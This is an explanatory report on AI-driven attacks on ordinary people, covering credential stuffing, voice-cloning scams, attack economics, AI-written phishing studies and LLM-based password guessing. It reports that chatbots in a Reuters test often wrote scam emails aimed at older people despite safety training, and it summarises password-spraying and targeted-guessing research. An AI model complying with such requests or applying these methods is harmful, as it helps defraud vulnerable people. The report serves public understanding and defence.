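# Can people protect themselves from AI-driven cyberattacks, or does defence need government action?

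## What are AI-driven attacks on ordinary people, and who could stop them?

An AI-driven attack on an ordinary person is a crime in which the offender uses AI to get into the person's online accounts or trick them out of money. The usual forms are bulk testing of stolen and guessed passwords, phishing (messages that lure people into entering their login details on a fake site) and phone calls in a copy of a relative's voice. All of these crimes are older than the AI now used in them. According to *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), published by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), AI is unlikely to change what attackers want but highly likely to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of their attacks.

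### A leaked password and a phone call

Suppose a woman opens an account at an online shoe shop with the password she uses for nearly everything. Thieves copy the shop's customer records, and her email address and password end up on a list that criminals trade. One of them runs software that tries every pair on the list at the login pages of other services, an attack called credential stuffing. The pair works at her email provider. The intruder can now read her mail and reset her passwords at other shops, because the reset links go to the same mailbox. She did nothing wrong that day, and she may notice only when a payment she never made appears on a statement.

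The theft works because a service checks credentials and doesn't identify the person using them. The user gives a name, usually an email address, and a credential, which is whatever the service accepts as proof of identity, such as a password, a login code or a key stored on a phone. If the credential matches the service's record, the service places a session token in the browser, a small piece of data that keeps the user logged in from page to page. After that the service checks only the token, so anybody who holds either the credential or the token can use the account as its owner would.

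Suppose a grandfather answers the phone and hears what sounds like his granddaughter crying. The caller says she has hurt someone in a car accident and needs bail money within the hour, and begs him not to tell her parents. The caller is using voice cloning, software that produces new speech in a person's voice from a recorded sample, such as a video the granddaughter posted. The phone may even show her number, because callers can fake the number a phone displays (caller ID spoofing). The grandfather logs in to his bank with his own password, on his own phone, and sends the money.

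Every machine involved in that phone call worked as it should, including the bank's computers, which confirmed that the credential was the grandfather's. A longer password or a second login step would not have helped, since the caller never tried to log in. The grandfather might have been saved by asking a question that only his granddaughter could answer, or by ringing her back on her usual number. The woman with the shoe-shop password had nothing to be suspicious of, because nobody spoke to her. Her case is an account takeover, in which someone other than the owner gains control of an online account by getting past its automated checks. The grandfather's is impersonation fraud, in which the attacker deceives a person by pretending to be someone else.

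Many real crimes combine deceiving a person with breaking into a system. For example, a caller may pose as the bank's fraud department and persuade a customer to read out a login code. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), the yearly tally from its Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), lists about 4,700 complaints of account takeover and $359.7 million in losses for 2025. Next to that figure, the report links to a notice about criminals who impersonate banks' support staff, so even some of the account takeovers in the official count began with a conversation.

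Criminals can commit both crimes without AI, but they use it to produce the voice, write the messages and, more recently, operate the computer. They do the last of these with AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks of many steps, such as using websites, with little human help. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), a warning issued on 5 December, describes signs of such agents: they decide faster than a person, quickly change requests that have failed, and immediately use any credential they find. Each of these saves a criminal time, which may make small targets worth the effort.

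### What each party controls

Five parties could interrupt one or both of these crimes.

People can choose their passwords, turn on a second login step, install updates and hang up on a suspicious caller. But the woman in the shoe-shop case had no say in how the shop stored her password or how many login attempts her email provider allows.

The online service runs the login page, so it decides which credentials to accept, how many wrong guesses to allow, how long a session token lasts and whether multi-factor authentication (MFA, a login that needs a second proof besides the password) is compulsory or optional. Only the service has the records that would reveal an attack spread across many accounts, such as one wrong password on each of fifty thousand accounts in an hour. Each customer would see at most one failed login, which means little on its own.

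Phone companies and banks can both interrupt a scam that uses a cloned voice. A phone company can check whether a displayed number is genuine and refuse to carry a suspicious call. It also controls whether somebody can move a customer's number to another SIM card and so receive login codes sent by text message. A bank can question, delay or refuse a payment, even one the real customer ordered.

The AI developer decides who may use its model and which requests the model will refuse, and it can close the accounts of customers who abuse it. It loses this control when it releases an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and alter. Resellers can also get around the controls on commercial models by selling access without the developer's knowledge. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reported the NCSC's view that attackers' costs have fallen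 largely because hacking software is now widely available in combination with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

The state regulates the companies that run login pages and phone lines, and only the state can arrest suspects or ask another country's police to do so. Because it doesn't run these services itself, it acts mainly through the companies or after the money has been stolen.

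### How large the problem is, and for whom

The most quoted official figures come from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), which received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, with reported losses of $20.877 billion. Of these, 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses were labelled "AI related", about 2% of the complaints and 4% of the money.

The FBI counts a complaint as AI related if the information in it refers to artificial intelligence. This tag is added to an ordinary crime type such as investment fraud, and nobody has to establish that the criminal used AI. The count may well include a victim who bought shares in an imaginary AI company. It omits a victim who answered a phishing email written by a chatbot unless the complaint mentions the chatbot, and few people could tell that one was used. Only 803 of the year's 191,561 phishing and spoofing complaints refer to AI, under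 half of one percent, which more plausibly reflects what victims noticed than what criminals used. Complaints that mentioned AI account for $632 million of the more than $8 billion lost to investment scams. The FBI takes this gap as a sign that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved, though AI may also have played no part in many of those scams. The tag was new in 2025, so there is no earlier year to compare it with.

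Investment scams make up about 71% of the reported AI-related losses. In these schemes, for instance, a fake video of a celebrity draws people into an investment club, or AI-written chat keeps thousands of prospects talking at once. Businesses reported losing a further $30 million to fraudulent payment requests that involved AI. Reported losses to "distress" scams, the FBI's name for calls like the one to the grandfather, were just over $5 million. That is small relative to the attention these calls get, but it leaves out families who never discover the trick or are too ashamed to report it. People aged 60 and over filed 14% of the AI-related complaints and reported 39% of the losses.

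The official warnings of late 2026 were about attacks on organisations rather than on ordinary people. On 24 November the NCSC announced "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI, and Martin reported that the incidents came from organisations in several sectors. The agency's notice, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, gives guidance on protecting "your organisation" and adds that none of the weaknesses the attackers used were new. The FBI's warning of 5 December describes campaigns since at least October against government, law enforcement and other critical sectors, and its recommendations are for people who run networks. (The FBI calls AI "super intelligence" because an executive order of the Trump administration requires it.) Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, pointed out that the advisory is aimed mainly at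 businesses and agencies.

So neither warning is evidence that more grandparents are getting calls. Both still matter to individuals, because organisations hold their records, and the shoe-shop case began with a theft from a shop. In October 2026 Quest Diagnostics, one of the largest American providers of medical laboratory services, disclosed unauthorised access to one of its systems, including some patient records. Patients could not have prevented this by choosing better passwords, whether or not AI was involved.

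### The advice given to the public

News organisations answered these alarms with lists of things to do at home. *How to secure your digital life* (Scribner, 2026), on the news site Axios, sorts the tasks into today, tomorrow and the long term. The list in *A 'code red' for cybersecurity?* (ABC News, 2026) overlaps a good deal with it, but is longer and covers money in more detail.

| Advice | Scribner | ABC News | What it could prevent |
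|---|---|---|---|
| Keep software up to date | yes | yes | Break-ins through known flaws in a phone or computer |
| A different password for every service, kept in a password manager | yes | yes | The shoe-shop password opening the mailbox |
| A second login step | yes | yes | A stolen password being enough by itself |
| Passkeys (login keys kept on the user's devices) for email and bank | yes | | A shop's leak or a fake site yielding a usable password |
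| A lock on the phone number | | yes | A thief moving the number and receiving login codes |
| A lock on transfers out of a retirement account | | yes | Loss of savings after a takeover |
| Credit freeze and a tax-filing PIN | | yes | Loans and tax refunds claimed in the victim's name |
| Backups | yes | | Loss of files, though not the break-in |
| A family code word | yes | yes | The call to the grandfather |
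| Hang up and contact the person or firm directly | yes | yes | The call to the grandfather, and fake bank staff |

Most of this advice protects accounts. Investment scams, in which victims send their own money to a scheme they believe in, dominate the AI-related losses recorded by the FBI. The only advice here that helps against them is ABC News' general suggestion to distrust unexpected contact and anyone who presses for a quick decision. ABC News told readers that they cannot personally defend against many of these attacks but can lock down much of their personal and financial information.

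### Can AI "crack the codes"?

Scribner explained the urgency by saying that AI is reaching the point where it can "crack the codes that keep our digital lives private". The claim stems from a real event on 2 December 2026, when the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged organisations to move to stronger encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. Apple, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and others backed the call. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, which carries and protects website traffic, went further. Torpey (2026), in *Cloudflare CEO Sparks Massive Crypto Sell-Off With Encryption Warning*, reported that Prince told his followers to assume that new AI-driven discoveries affect any system using RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography. Browsers and websites commonly use these two families of mathematics to agree on a secret key and to prove that the site is genuine.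 In an interview with Nolan (2026), in *‘This isn’t over’*, Prince said AI was on course to break some of that mathematics.

Experts disagree about how close this is to a working attack, and outsiders cannot settle the question because Prince says he was briefed and cannot yet share the details. Cryptographers told Torpey that the danger may be overstated. Landymore (2026), in *The CEO of Cloudflare Is “Vagueposting About the End of the Internet”*, noted that Cloudflare sells protection of this kind and that its shares rose 15% after the warning. He also mentioned a paper Anthropic had published days earlier, which described attacks on several encryption methods meant to resist quantum computers, though nobody could carry out those attacks in practice. The NSA, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House cyber office acknowledged the advances but judged that they "do not present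 an immediate and widespread threat", while asking organisations to hurry with the change. Scribner's claim that advanced AI can now exploit the encryption behind almost everything people own goes well beyond that assessment.

Most account theft also doesn't involve breaking encryption. In the shoe-shop case, the encryption between browser and email provider worked perfectly, and it protected the intruder's login just as it had protected the owner's. In its December warning, the FBI listed tools it had found on the attackers' machines, including some for checking stolen credentials and for password spraying, which means trying a few common passwords on very many accounts. Someone who could read encrypted traffic at will would have little use for either. Offline guessing is the closest ordinary account theft comes to codebreaking. A thief who has copied a service's scrambled password records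 tests guesses against them until one fits. This works because the password was guessable, and it doesn't break the scrambling method.

If RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography were broken in practice, households could do very little except install fixes made by others. Passkeys would need fixing too, since most of them rely on elliptic-curve signatures. In *How to Protect Yourself Online After Cloudfare’s Warning Over AI Encryption*, Skinner assigns much of the work to technology companies, financial institutions and other online services. Erica Portnoy, a technologist at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, told her that the main thing for ordinary Americans is to keep their software up to date, so that they get fixes as soon as companies release them.

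## Has AI made ordinary people worth attacking?

People often ignore security advice because they think nobody would bother to attack them, and for years that was a fairly good reason. In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, Microsoft researchers Florêncio and Herley (2011) argued that most people escaped harm because criminals would have lost money by attacking them one at a time. That argument depends on what an attack costs, and AI lowers that cost.

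### Why most people escaped

Florêncio and Herley asked why more internet users weren't harmed, given that most of the some two billion people then online ignored most of the security advice they received. In one survey, 90% of people used the same password on more than one account. Yet estimates put the share of users who lost control of an account in a given year below 5%. If people were only as safe as their weakest protection, far more would have been harmed.

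The explanation rests on five premises about criminals who want money:

1. Internet users vastly outnumber attackers, so most people can't have an attacker of their own who studies them for weaknesses.
2. Attacking in bulk is cheap. Reaching millions of people costs little more than reaching thousands, whereas singling out one person costs far more per head.
3. Criminals can't tell beforehand who has a weak password or a full bank account. They find out only by attacking, and they pay for the attempts that fail.
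4. Attackers compete. If a hundred of them try the same ten common passwords, all hundred get into the same accounts and have to share what is there.
5. Somebody else may stop the theft. A bank can notice an odd transfer and block it even after a thief has the password.

An attack therefore has to be profitable on average across everyone the criminal tries it on. Many attacks aren't, even when some of the targets would have been profitable victims. Criminals then drop the attack, so the people who would have fallen for it are protected by everyone else's caution, an effect economists call free riding.

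One of the paper's examples is a bank customer who has $100 in her account and uses her dog's name as the password. Suppose 1% of customers do this, and a program can find the dog's name online for 1% of people and the bank username for 1%. Multiplying these gives one successful break-in for every million people attacked, or an average gain of a hundredth of a cent per person. If a hundred attackers have the same idea, each can expect only a hundredth of that, so the password isn't worth exploiting even though it is weak.

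### The condition for a profitable attack

In its simplest form, an attack pays when

success rate × takings from each success > cost per target.

Florêncio and Herley wrote a more detailed version. They multiply the chance of success against each person by the gain, add up the results, and multiply the total by the chance that no bank or other company blocks the theft. The attack is profitable if the result exceeds the cost of the whole campaign. Dividing both sides by the number of targets gives the simple form, as long as the people who are easiest to fool are no richer or poorer than the rest.

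Suppose a criminal phones people, deceives 1% of them and takes $300 from each victim. The average call brings in $3. If each call costs $5 in labour, the criminal loses $2 a call and gives up. If a machine can make the call for 10 cents, the criminal gains $2.90 a call, or $290,000 from 100,000 people, even though those people are no richer or more gullible than before.

| Invented case | Average takings per target | Cost per target | Result |
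|---|---|---|---|
| A person makes the calls | $3.00 | $5.00 | $2.00 loss |
| A machine makes the calls | $3.00 | $0.10 | $2.90 profit |
| A machine calls, and banks block 90% of the payments | $0.30 | $0.10 | $0.20 profit |
| A machine calls, banks block 90%, and only 0.2% of people fall for it | $0.06 | $0.10 | $0.04 loss |

Defences therefore still matter when labour is cheap, but it takes more of them to make the scam unprofitable. In the hypothetical example, neither blocked payments nor warier customers would be enough alone.

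Cheap labour doesn't make every attack profitable. Trying the dog's name as a bank password would lose money even at a cost of a tenth of a cent per person, because it would bring in only a hundredth of a cent. AI could change that only by finding out more about each person. If a program could discover the dog's name and bank username of every customer, the takings would rise to a dollar per person, or to one cent if a hundred attackers shared them. So it matters most whether AI can do this research, as well as send messages and make calls.

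### What the research on each person costs

In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) argued that large language models (LLMs), the type of AI behind chatbots, could let criminals make careful, personal attacks on ordinary people in large numbers. Some of them worked for Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which make such models. Until now, they argued, criminals had to choose between reaching millions of people with something crude, such as credential stuffing, and spending heavily on one rich target, such as a bank. Personal attacks on the average person were rare because they took too much human work, but a language model can adapt to each victim without using anybody's time. Its mistakes matter little to a thief, because if 10% of the attempts fail when the model makes something up, the takings fall by only about 10%.

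In their main experiments, the researchers assumed that a criminal had already broken into someone's computer, and they measured what a model could find there. They used about half a million emails sent and received by 150 employees of Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001. A conventional search tool found just over 300 passwords, and about three in ten of the items it flagged were false alarms. A language model found more than 600, and fewer than one in twenty of the items it flagged were false alarms. Searching all the emails cost $1.50 with the conventional tool and $60 to $100 with the cheapest suitable models. The extra expense would pay off if a stolen password was worth more than about 40 cents. The researchers warned against reading much into the exact counts, since people now send far fewer passwords by email.

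A stronger model then read each employee's whole correspondence and correctly worked out that one man was having an affair with a colleague. A blackmailer could use that, and no keyword search would have found it. But running this model over all the emails would have cost several thousand dollars, or tens of dollars per employee, and the researchers reported finding just one affair. Searching images was also expensive for what it found. Among a million images from the web, a model helped them find 12 that contained real financial information. At about one cent per image searched, that is roughly $800 for each of the 12.

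Carlini and colleagues said some of their attacks were still too expensive to use widely, but expected falling prices to change that. One of OpenAI's later, smaller models found passwords more accurately than the original GPT-4, at less than a hundredth of the price. Another fall of that size would cut the cost of reading a whole mailbox from tens of dollars to tens of cents. In the invented phone scam, a fall on that scale turned a loss into a profit.

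Two of their results concern people who had been protected by their language or by the obscurity of their software. In Arabic, Bengali and Mandarin, the conventional tool found only 21 passwords, against more than 300 in the same emails in English. The language model's results varied by no more than about 6% between languages. The other result concerns obscure software. If finding a flaw costs a thousand dollars, a program with a few hundred users isn't worth a criminal's attention. The researchers had a model examine 200 browser extensions (small add-on programs), each with fewer than 1,000 users. This cost $270 and turned up 19 real flaws, three of them serious. They reported the flaws, but only one developer replied and fixed the problem. Users of the other flawed extensions could only uninstall them, if they ever heard of the flaws.

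### How well AI-written emails work

AI's cheap labour is useful to a criminal only if it does the job about as well as a person. Heiding and colleagues (2024) tested this for spear phishing (phishing with messages written for a particular person) in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*. They divided 101 people into four groups and counted how many clicked the link in an email. Ordinary, untailored phishing emails got 12% of recipients to click, while emails by human experts got 54%. A program that gathered information about each person, wrote the message and sent it without help also got 54%, and with some human involvement it got 56%.

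The study was small, with about 25 people in each group if the groups were about equal. A result of 54% is therefore compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 35% to 73%, so the program may be noticeably better or worse than the experts. The gap between 12% and 54%, however, is too wide to be plausibly due to chance. After clicking, the victim must still type in a password or send money, so these figures are an upper limit on the success rate in the condition above.

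Heiding also worked on a test with older people, which Reuters published in September 2025 in *We set out to craft a phishing scam*. Reporters asked half a dozen well-known chatbots to write emails that would deceive older people and to help with planning, including the best time of day to send them. The chatbots often complied despite their safety training. According to MediaPost, the reporters chose the nine most convincing emails, which came from five chatbots, and tested them on 108 older Americans who were unpaid volunteers. About 11% (around 12 people) clicked, and five of the nine emails got at least one click.

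The 11% click rate is close to the 12% for untailored emails in Heiding's earlier experiment and far below the 54% for tailored ones. Nine emails shared among 108 people can't have been written for each of them, which may explain the low rate, although the two studies also used different people and different messages. If that explanation is right, fluent writing adds little and most of the gain comes from researching the victim, which used to take a person's time. Even so, an 11% click rate could be profitable for a criminal. If one in a hundred of the people who clicked lost $300, the criminal would make 33 cents per email sent, and an automated email costs much less than that.

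There is little newer evidence on how many real targets would fall for such emails, probably because it is hard to collect ethically. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) tested emails that AI wrote using people's public social media posts, but the researchers considered it unethical to measure how well the emails worked on the people targeted. Instead, they showed one group of volunteers three of the AI-written emails and another group three real phishing emails. Both groups also saw two harmless emails and were asked how suspicious the messages seemed. This can show whether an email is convincing, but it gives no success rate to compare with the cost.

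### What criminals did in 2026

Some criminals are already replacing paid labour with machines. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 8 September, reports the best-known case. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes an attacker, apparently after money, who broke into an organisation's cloud systems and then set up a group of AI agents around a coding chatbot. The agents collected thousands of credentials. Google called this "an agent-enabled mass credential harvesting campaign in under six hours", as quoted in eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools*. The six hours cover the collecting but not the original break-in. Even if "thousands" means only two thousand, the agents averaged less than eleven seconds per credential. ITPro pointed out that such speed and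 scale usually belong to larger groups with more resources.

By November Google's researchers believed they had found the first attack run by AI from start to finish without human direction. The targets seem to have been French media, entertainment and education websites, according to *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026). The system watched for security fixes to widely used software, worked out what flaw each one repaired and attacked sites that still had it. Otto also reported that hundreds of supposed attack programs appeared within days after the makers of PHP, a language many websites run on, fixed two flaws on 21 October. Most didn't work and were probably written by AI. That fits Carlini's point that an attacker who pays almost nothing for an attempt can afford many bad ones.

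Microsoft (2026) was more restrained in a summary of its *Digital Defense Report* for July 2025 to June 2026. It found that AI creates no new class of attack but "collapses the effort needed to find and exploit existing attack paths", that the volume of intrusions run by AI was still low, and that people still directed most of the complex ones. In a laboratory test, two of the most advanced models completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network without human help, though nobody was defending it. The first documented case of automated ransomware extortion came in early July 2026, just after the period the report covers, and Britain's NCSC dated a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks from September, so "low" describes the situation in the summer better than in December.

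Microsoft also estimated that open-weight models, which anyone can download and developers can't control after release, are about seven months behind closed ones at running attacks. It dates the laboratory demonstrations of complete attacks to April to June 2026, so if the gap stays the same, open-weight models will reach that level between November 2026 and January 2027. Controls on the leading models therefore delay free access to this ability by some months.

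Microsoft and Google both sell security products, and Google owns Mandiant, a firm that companies hire after a break-in, so both gain from alarming news. Microsoft's finding that volumes were low is more believable than its slogan that AI is "changing the physics of cybersecurity", because the finding runs against that interest. Both companies were also writing mainly for organisations. Their cases show that criminals have the tools, but the cases are weak evidence that many criminals have used them against people with a few hundred dollars to lose.

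### Who can still rely on "nobody would bother with me"

Some people were worth attacking even before AI. Florêncio and Herley left out of their analysis attackers who know their victim, such as a former partner, and attackers with motives other than money. A person with that kind of enemy has to worry about every weak point. The rich and prominent were always worth some effort too. Herley argues in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* that a criminal who spends time on each victim has to find people who are much richer than average and whose wealth is visible from outside.

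People who reuse passwords have less protection than the old argument suggested. Florêncio and Herley thought a stolen Facebook password would seldom open a bank account, partly because the thief would still have to find the bank username. But many services now accept an email address as the username, and leaked password lists usually include email addresses. This exposed the woman in the shoe-shop case, and the attack on her was easy enough to try on everybody long before AI.

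AI has most increased the risk for people who have modest savings and relatives who post about the family online. Swindlers used to have too little to gain from spending an afternoon researching them or an hour on the phone, which protected them from tailored emails and from calls like the one to the grandfather. AI can do that work, which removes most of the protection. Banks' fraud checks also help less when the victim sends the money. The recorded harm is small so far, judging by the FBI's count of distress scams. The old argument that ordinary people aren't worth attacking still holds best for tricks that would succeed on very few people, like guessing a dog's name, and for those that still cost a lot per victim, like searching a whole mailbox for secrets.

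Other people's caution also protects careless people less than it used to. In the invented $300 scam, a criminal who pays $5 a call gives up once fewer than one person in 60 falls for it, while one who pays 10 cents carries on until fewer than one in 3,000 does.

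## Does a good password stop automated guessing?

A long, random password used for only one account will withstand almost any amount of guessing. Few passwords are like that, because people pick ones they can remember and reuse them. Criminals exploit those habits in three main ways, each of which requires them to know something beforehand.

| Attack | What the attacker must already have | Usual tries per account | Password that withstands it |
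|---|---|---|---|
| Credential stuffing | The person's username and password from another service | One | One used nowhere else |
| Password spraying | Many usernames and a few common passwords | A few | Any that is not common |
| Targeted guessing | The person's details, or another of their passwords | As many as the service allows | One with no link to the person or their other passwords |

### What criminals already know

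Credential stuffing involves no real guessing. The software that opened the shoe-shop customer's mailbox already had the right password. Langlois (2025) explains in *Additional 2025 DBIR research on credential stuffing* that such software tries each account only once, so its attempts are hard to tell from ordinary logins. Langlois, the lead data scientist at Verizon's business division, examined two years of records from services that handle logins for companies. Credential stuffing made up 19% of all login attempts on a typical day and 44% on the worst day. The share may be higher or lower for private accounts.

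The password lists behind these attacks are huge and contain many useless entries. Troy Hunt (2025), in *2 Billion Email Addresses Were Exposed, and We Indexed Them All*, describes a collection of 1.96 billion email addresses and 1.3 billion different passwords that criminals had posted in various places. Hunt runs Have I Been Pwned, a free service that tells people whether their details have leaked. He asked a few subscribers about the passwords listed beside their addresses. Several had last used theirs about ten years earlier, and some did not recognise theirs at all. But one man was still using a password on the list, which was an older one of his with two exclamation marks added. Another subscriber still had live accounts with an eight-character password on the list. It contained a capital, a small letter, a digit and a symbol, as many sites demand, but this complexity no longer mattered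 because criminals had the whole password.

Password spraying doesn't require leaked data from its targets, because the attacker tries only passwords that are popular everywhere. According to Help Net Security's *What Microsoft’s 2025 report reveals about the new rules of engagement* (2025), Microsoft found that more than 97% of attacks on login identities used spraying or brute force (trying many passwords in turn). These methods need enormous numbers of attempts, so their share of stolen accounts may be far smaller.

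Targeted guessing means drawing up a list of likely passwords for one person. It can succeed where stuffing fails, because many people who avoid reusing a password only change it slightly. *Pass2Edit* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2023) cites research in which 21% to 33% of users edited an existing password when they opened a new account. If the shoe-shop customer had used "Shark0301" at the shop and "shark03" for her email, stuffing would have failed, but a program that knew the first password might soon have guessed the second.

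An attacker without an old password can base guesses on names, birthdays and usernames. *Profiling for Pennies* (2026) found that an AI agent could compile a fuller profile of a named person than human experts could, for about the price of a cup of coffee.

### What limits on attempts can do

All three attacks take place at the live login page, where the service can count failures and refuse further attempts. This is called online guessing. The current American guidance on limiting it is *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes for federal agencies and many companies also follow. It requires a service to disable a password after at most 100 consecutive failures on one account. The owner must then prove who they are before using a password there again.

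A limit of 100 wrong guesses is a compromise. A random six-digit login code has a million possible values, so 100 guesses give an attacker one chance in 10,000. A service may set a lower limit, but then forgetful customers lock themselves out more often, and it becomes easier for someone else to lock a customer out deliberately by typing wrong passwords.

An attacker can stay below the limit by spreading attempts over many accounts, because the service counts failures separately for each account. If an attacker tries the same five common passwords on a million customers' accounts, and one customer in 200 uses one of them, the attacker gets into 5,000 accounts without any account recording more than five failures. The service could still spot the pattern by looking at its records across all accounts, but attackers make this harder by sending their attempts through many intermediary computers,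 so that the attempts do not all seem to come from one place.

NIST also recommends that a service reset its count of failed attempts once the owner logs in, since someone who has just typed the right password is probably not an attacker. But this means an attacker could make three wrong guesses a day against someone who logs in daily, more than 1,000 a year, without reaching the limit. Li and Wang (2026), in *Targeted Password Guessing Using k-Nearest Neighbors*, cite a measurement in which ten of the world's most visited websites allowed between 120 and 1,440 attempts a day. An older survey cited by Wang and colleagues found that only 65% of leading sites used measures such as attempt limits and lockouts.

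### How often trained programs guess right

A limit of 100 tries protects people only if their passwords are not among the attacker's first 100 guesses, so researchers have tested how many passwords a program can find in 100 guesses.

Zou, An and Wang (2025), in *Password Guessing Using Large Language Models*, adapted general open-weight language models to guess passwords by adding a small part trained on passwords and leaving the rest of each model unchanged. Given personal details about each user, their system, PassLLM, guessed the passwords of 12.54% to 31.63% of ordinary users within 100 tries, depending on the test.

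These rates suggest that if a profile costs $4, each correct password would cost about $13 to $32. That is far more than credential stuffing costs, but it could be worth paying to get into an email account that controls a bank login. The estimate assumes that the profile contains the same details the researchers used, and it ignores accounts with a second login step.

Li and Wang tested what happens when an attacker knows one of a person's other passwords. They matched email addresses across 12 collections of leaked passwords, 4.8 billion in all, to find people whose passwords had leaked from more than one service. Their program, KNNGuess, took a person's password from one service and guessed the one from another. It had learned from other people's password pairs how people choose a new password when they already have one. Some make a small edit ("Shark0301" becomes "shark03"), some switch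 to a popular password ("loveu4ever"), and some keep the pattern but change the word ("Bear11").

| Tries allowed | Ordinary users, altered passwords only | Security-savvy users, altered passwords only | Ordinary users, identical passwords included | Security-savvy users, identical passwords included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19.72% | 5.91% | 42.98% | 22.95% |
| 100 | 25.40% | 10.26% | 47.10% | 26.61% |
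| 1,000 | 30.62% | 15.89% | 50.72% | 31.24% |

"Altered passwords only" leaves out people who had the same password at both services. The "security-savvy" users had accounts with a web-hosting company. Most of its customers run websites, so these users may know more about security than most people. The program still guessed about one in ten of their altered passwords within 100 tries, and more than a quarter when identical passwords are included.

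Cutting the limit from 100 tries to 10 would lower the attacker's success rate only from about 25% to about 20% against ordinary users' altered passwords, and from 47% to 43% when identical passwords are included. Roughly 29% of these users had the same password at both services, so a single try was enough for them.

Better AI has improved these results only slightly in recent years. In 2023 Wang and colleagues reported that their program Pass2Edit guessed 24.2% of ordinary users' altered passwords and 11.7% of security-savvy users' within 100 tries. On Li and Wang's test data, Pass2Edit scored 23.46% and 9.67%, and their newer program beat it by about two percentage points for ordinary users and less than one for security-savvy users. The older program could already guess many of the predictable passwords, and the rest are hard for any program to guess.

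Attackers may guess more passwords by combining sources of information. In *MDIGuess*, Tang, Peng and colleagues (2026) combined old passwords, personal details and lists of popular passwords, and guessed an average of 35.14% of passwords within 1,000 tries. They report an average improvement of about 44% over four earlier methods. Their percentages are not directly comparable with Li and Wang's because the test data differed.

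All these experiments used leaked datasets rather than live websites. The researchers checked whether the real password appeared among the program's first guesses. A live site might have blocked the attempts or asked for a second login step, so the percentages overstate how many accounts an attacker would take over. The leaks Li and Wang used also date from 2011 to 2021, and some people have since moved to generated passwords. On the other hand, KNNGuess was given only one other password per person, while a real criminal may find several.

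### Why a chatbot guesses badly

A program that gets 100 guesses at a password has to try the most likely ones first, so it needs an estimate of how often people add a birth year to a surname or an exclamation mark to an old password. Programs like KNNGuess learn this from millions of real passwords. A chatbot has learned mostly from ordinary writing, so it can produce strings that look like passwords without having learned which ones people are most likely to choose.

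In *When Intelligence Fails*, Rehman, Shah and colleagues (2025) gave three small general-purpose models 20,000 invented user profiles, with names, birthdates and hobbies, and asked for ten likely passwords for each. The best model found 1.34% of the passwords, even though the researchers made the test easier by ignoring capitals and symbols. Simple traditional methods, such as combining personal details by fixed rules, found between 17% and 31%.

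This experiment provides little evidence about the best models of 2026. The three models were tiny by current standards, and the profiles were invented, so the traditional methods may have suited the way the data were made better than they suit real people. The scores also cannot be compared with PassLLM's because the models had only ten guesses per profile. However, Zou and colleagues report that ChatGPT-4o, a much stronger model, had trouble guessing accurately because it lacked training for the task.

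General knowledge of language helps a model guess passwords even when it has also been trained on leaked ones. *PassGPT+* (2026) compared a program trained only on leaked passwords with a general language model that was then trained on leaks, and the second did significantly better. Anyone with suitable leaked data can give an open-weight model the same training, so a chatbot's refusal to guess passwords protects people very little.

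### When the thief has the password file

A careful service stores a hash of each customer's password instead of the password itself. It computes the hash with a function that is easy to run but impractical to reverse. At login, it hashes what the user typed and compares the result with the stored hash. A thief who has copied the hashes can hash guesses offline, where nobody limits the number of attempts. According to NIST's *Strength of Passwords*, attackers can compute many billions of hashes a second.

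A standard American keyboard has 94 printable characters besides the space, so a random 12-character password is one of 94¹², or about 4.8 × 10²³, possibilities. An attacker who made 100 online guesses would have about one chance in 5 × 10²¹ of finding it. A thief with a great deal of equipment, who could make 10¹² guesses a second offline, would have to search half the possibilities on average to find it.

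| Random password | Possibilities | Time to search half, at 10¹² guesses a second |
|---|---|---|
| 8 characters of any kind | 6.1 × 10¹⁵ | 51 minutes |
| 15 small letters | 1.7 × 10²¹ | 27 years |
| 6 words from a list of 7,776 | 2.2 × 10²³ | 3,500 years |
| 12 characters of any kind | 4.8 × 10²³ | 7,500 years |

The thief could try every possible eight-character password in under two hours. Length can make up for a smaller choice of characters. A password of 17 lowercase letters is stronger than one of 12 characters of every kind, although one of 15 lowercase letters is weaker.

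The service can slow the thief down by choosing a hash function that takes a lot of computing. If each guess took a million times as much computing, trying every eight-character password would take about 190 years instead of under two hours. Services should also add a different random value, called a salt, to each password before hashing it. Two customers with the same password then have different hashes, so the thief has to attack each one separately. NIST requires both measures, but customers cannot see whether a service has taken them.

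The table applies only to passwords that a machine or dice chose at random. A dog's name followed by a birth year and an exclamation mark can be 12 characters long, but it is far easier to guess than a random password of that length, which is one of 4.8 × 10²³ possibilities. If a predictable password is among the thief's first billion guesses, he will reach it in about 17 minutes even at the slower speed.

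In *MAYA*, Corrias, De Gaspari and colleagues (2025) tested six trained programs on eight leaked datasets of passwords that people had chosen themselves. They allowed up to 500 million guesses, which the thief in the example would get through in half a thousandth of a second. Longer passwords were harder to guess, but each increase in length helped less than the one before, probably because people lengthen passwords in predictable ways, such as by adding a year. With random passwords, by contrast, every extra character multiplies the thief's work by 94.

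### One random password for each account

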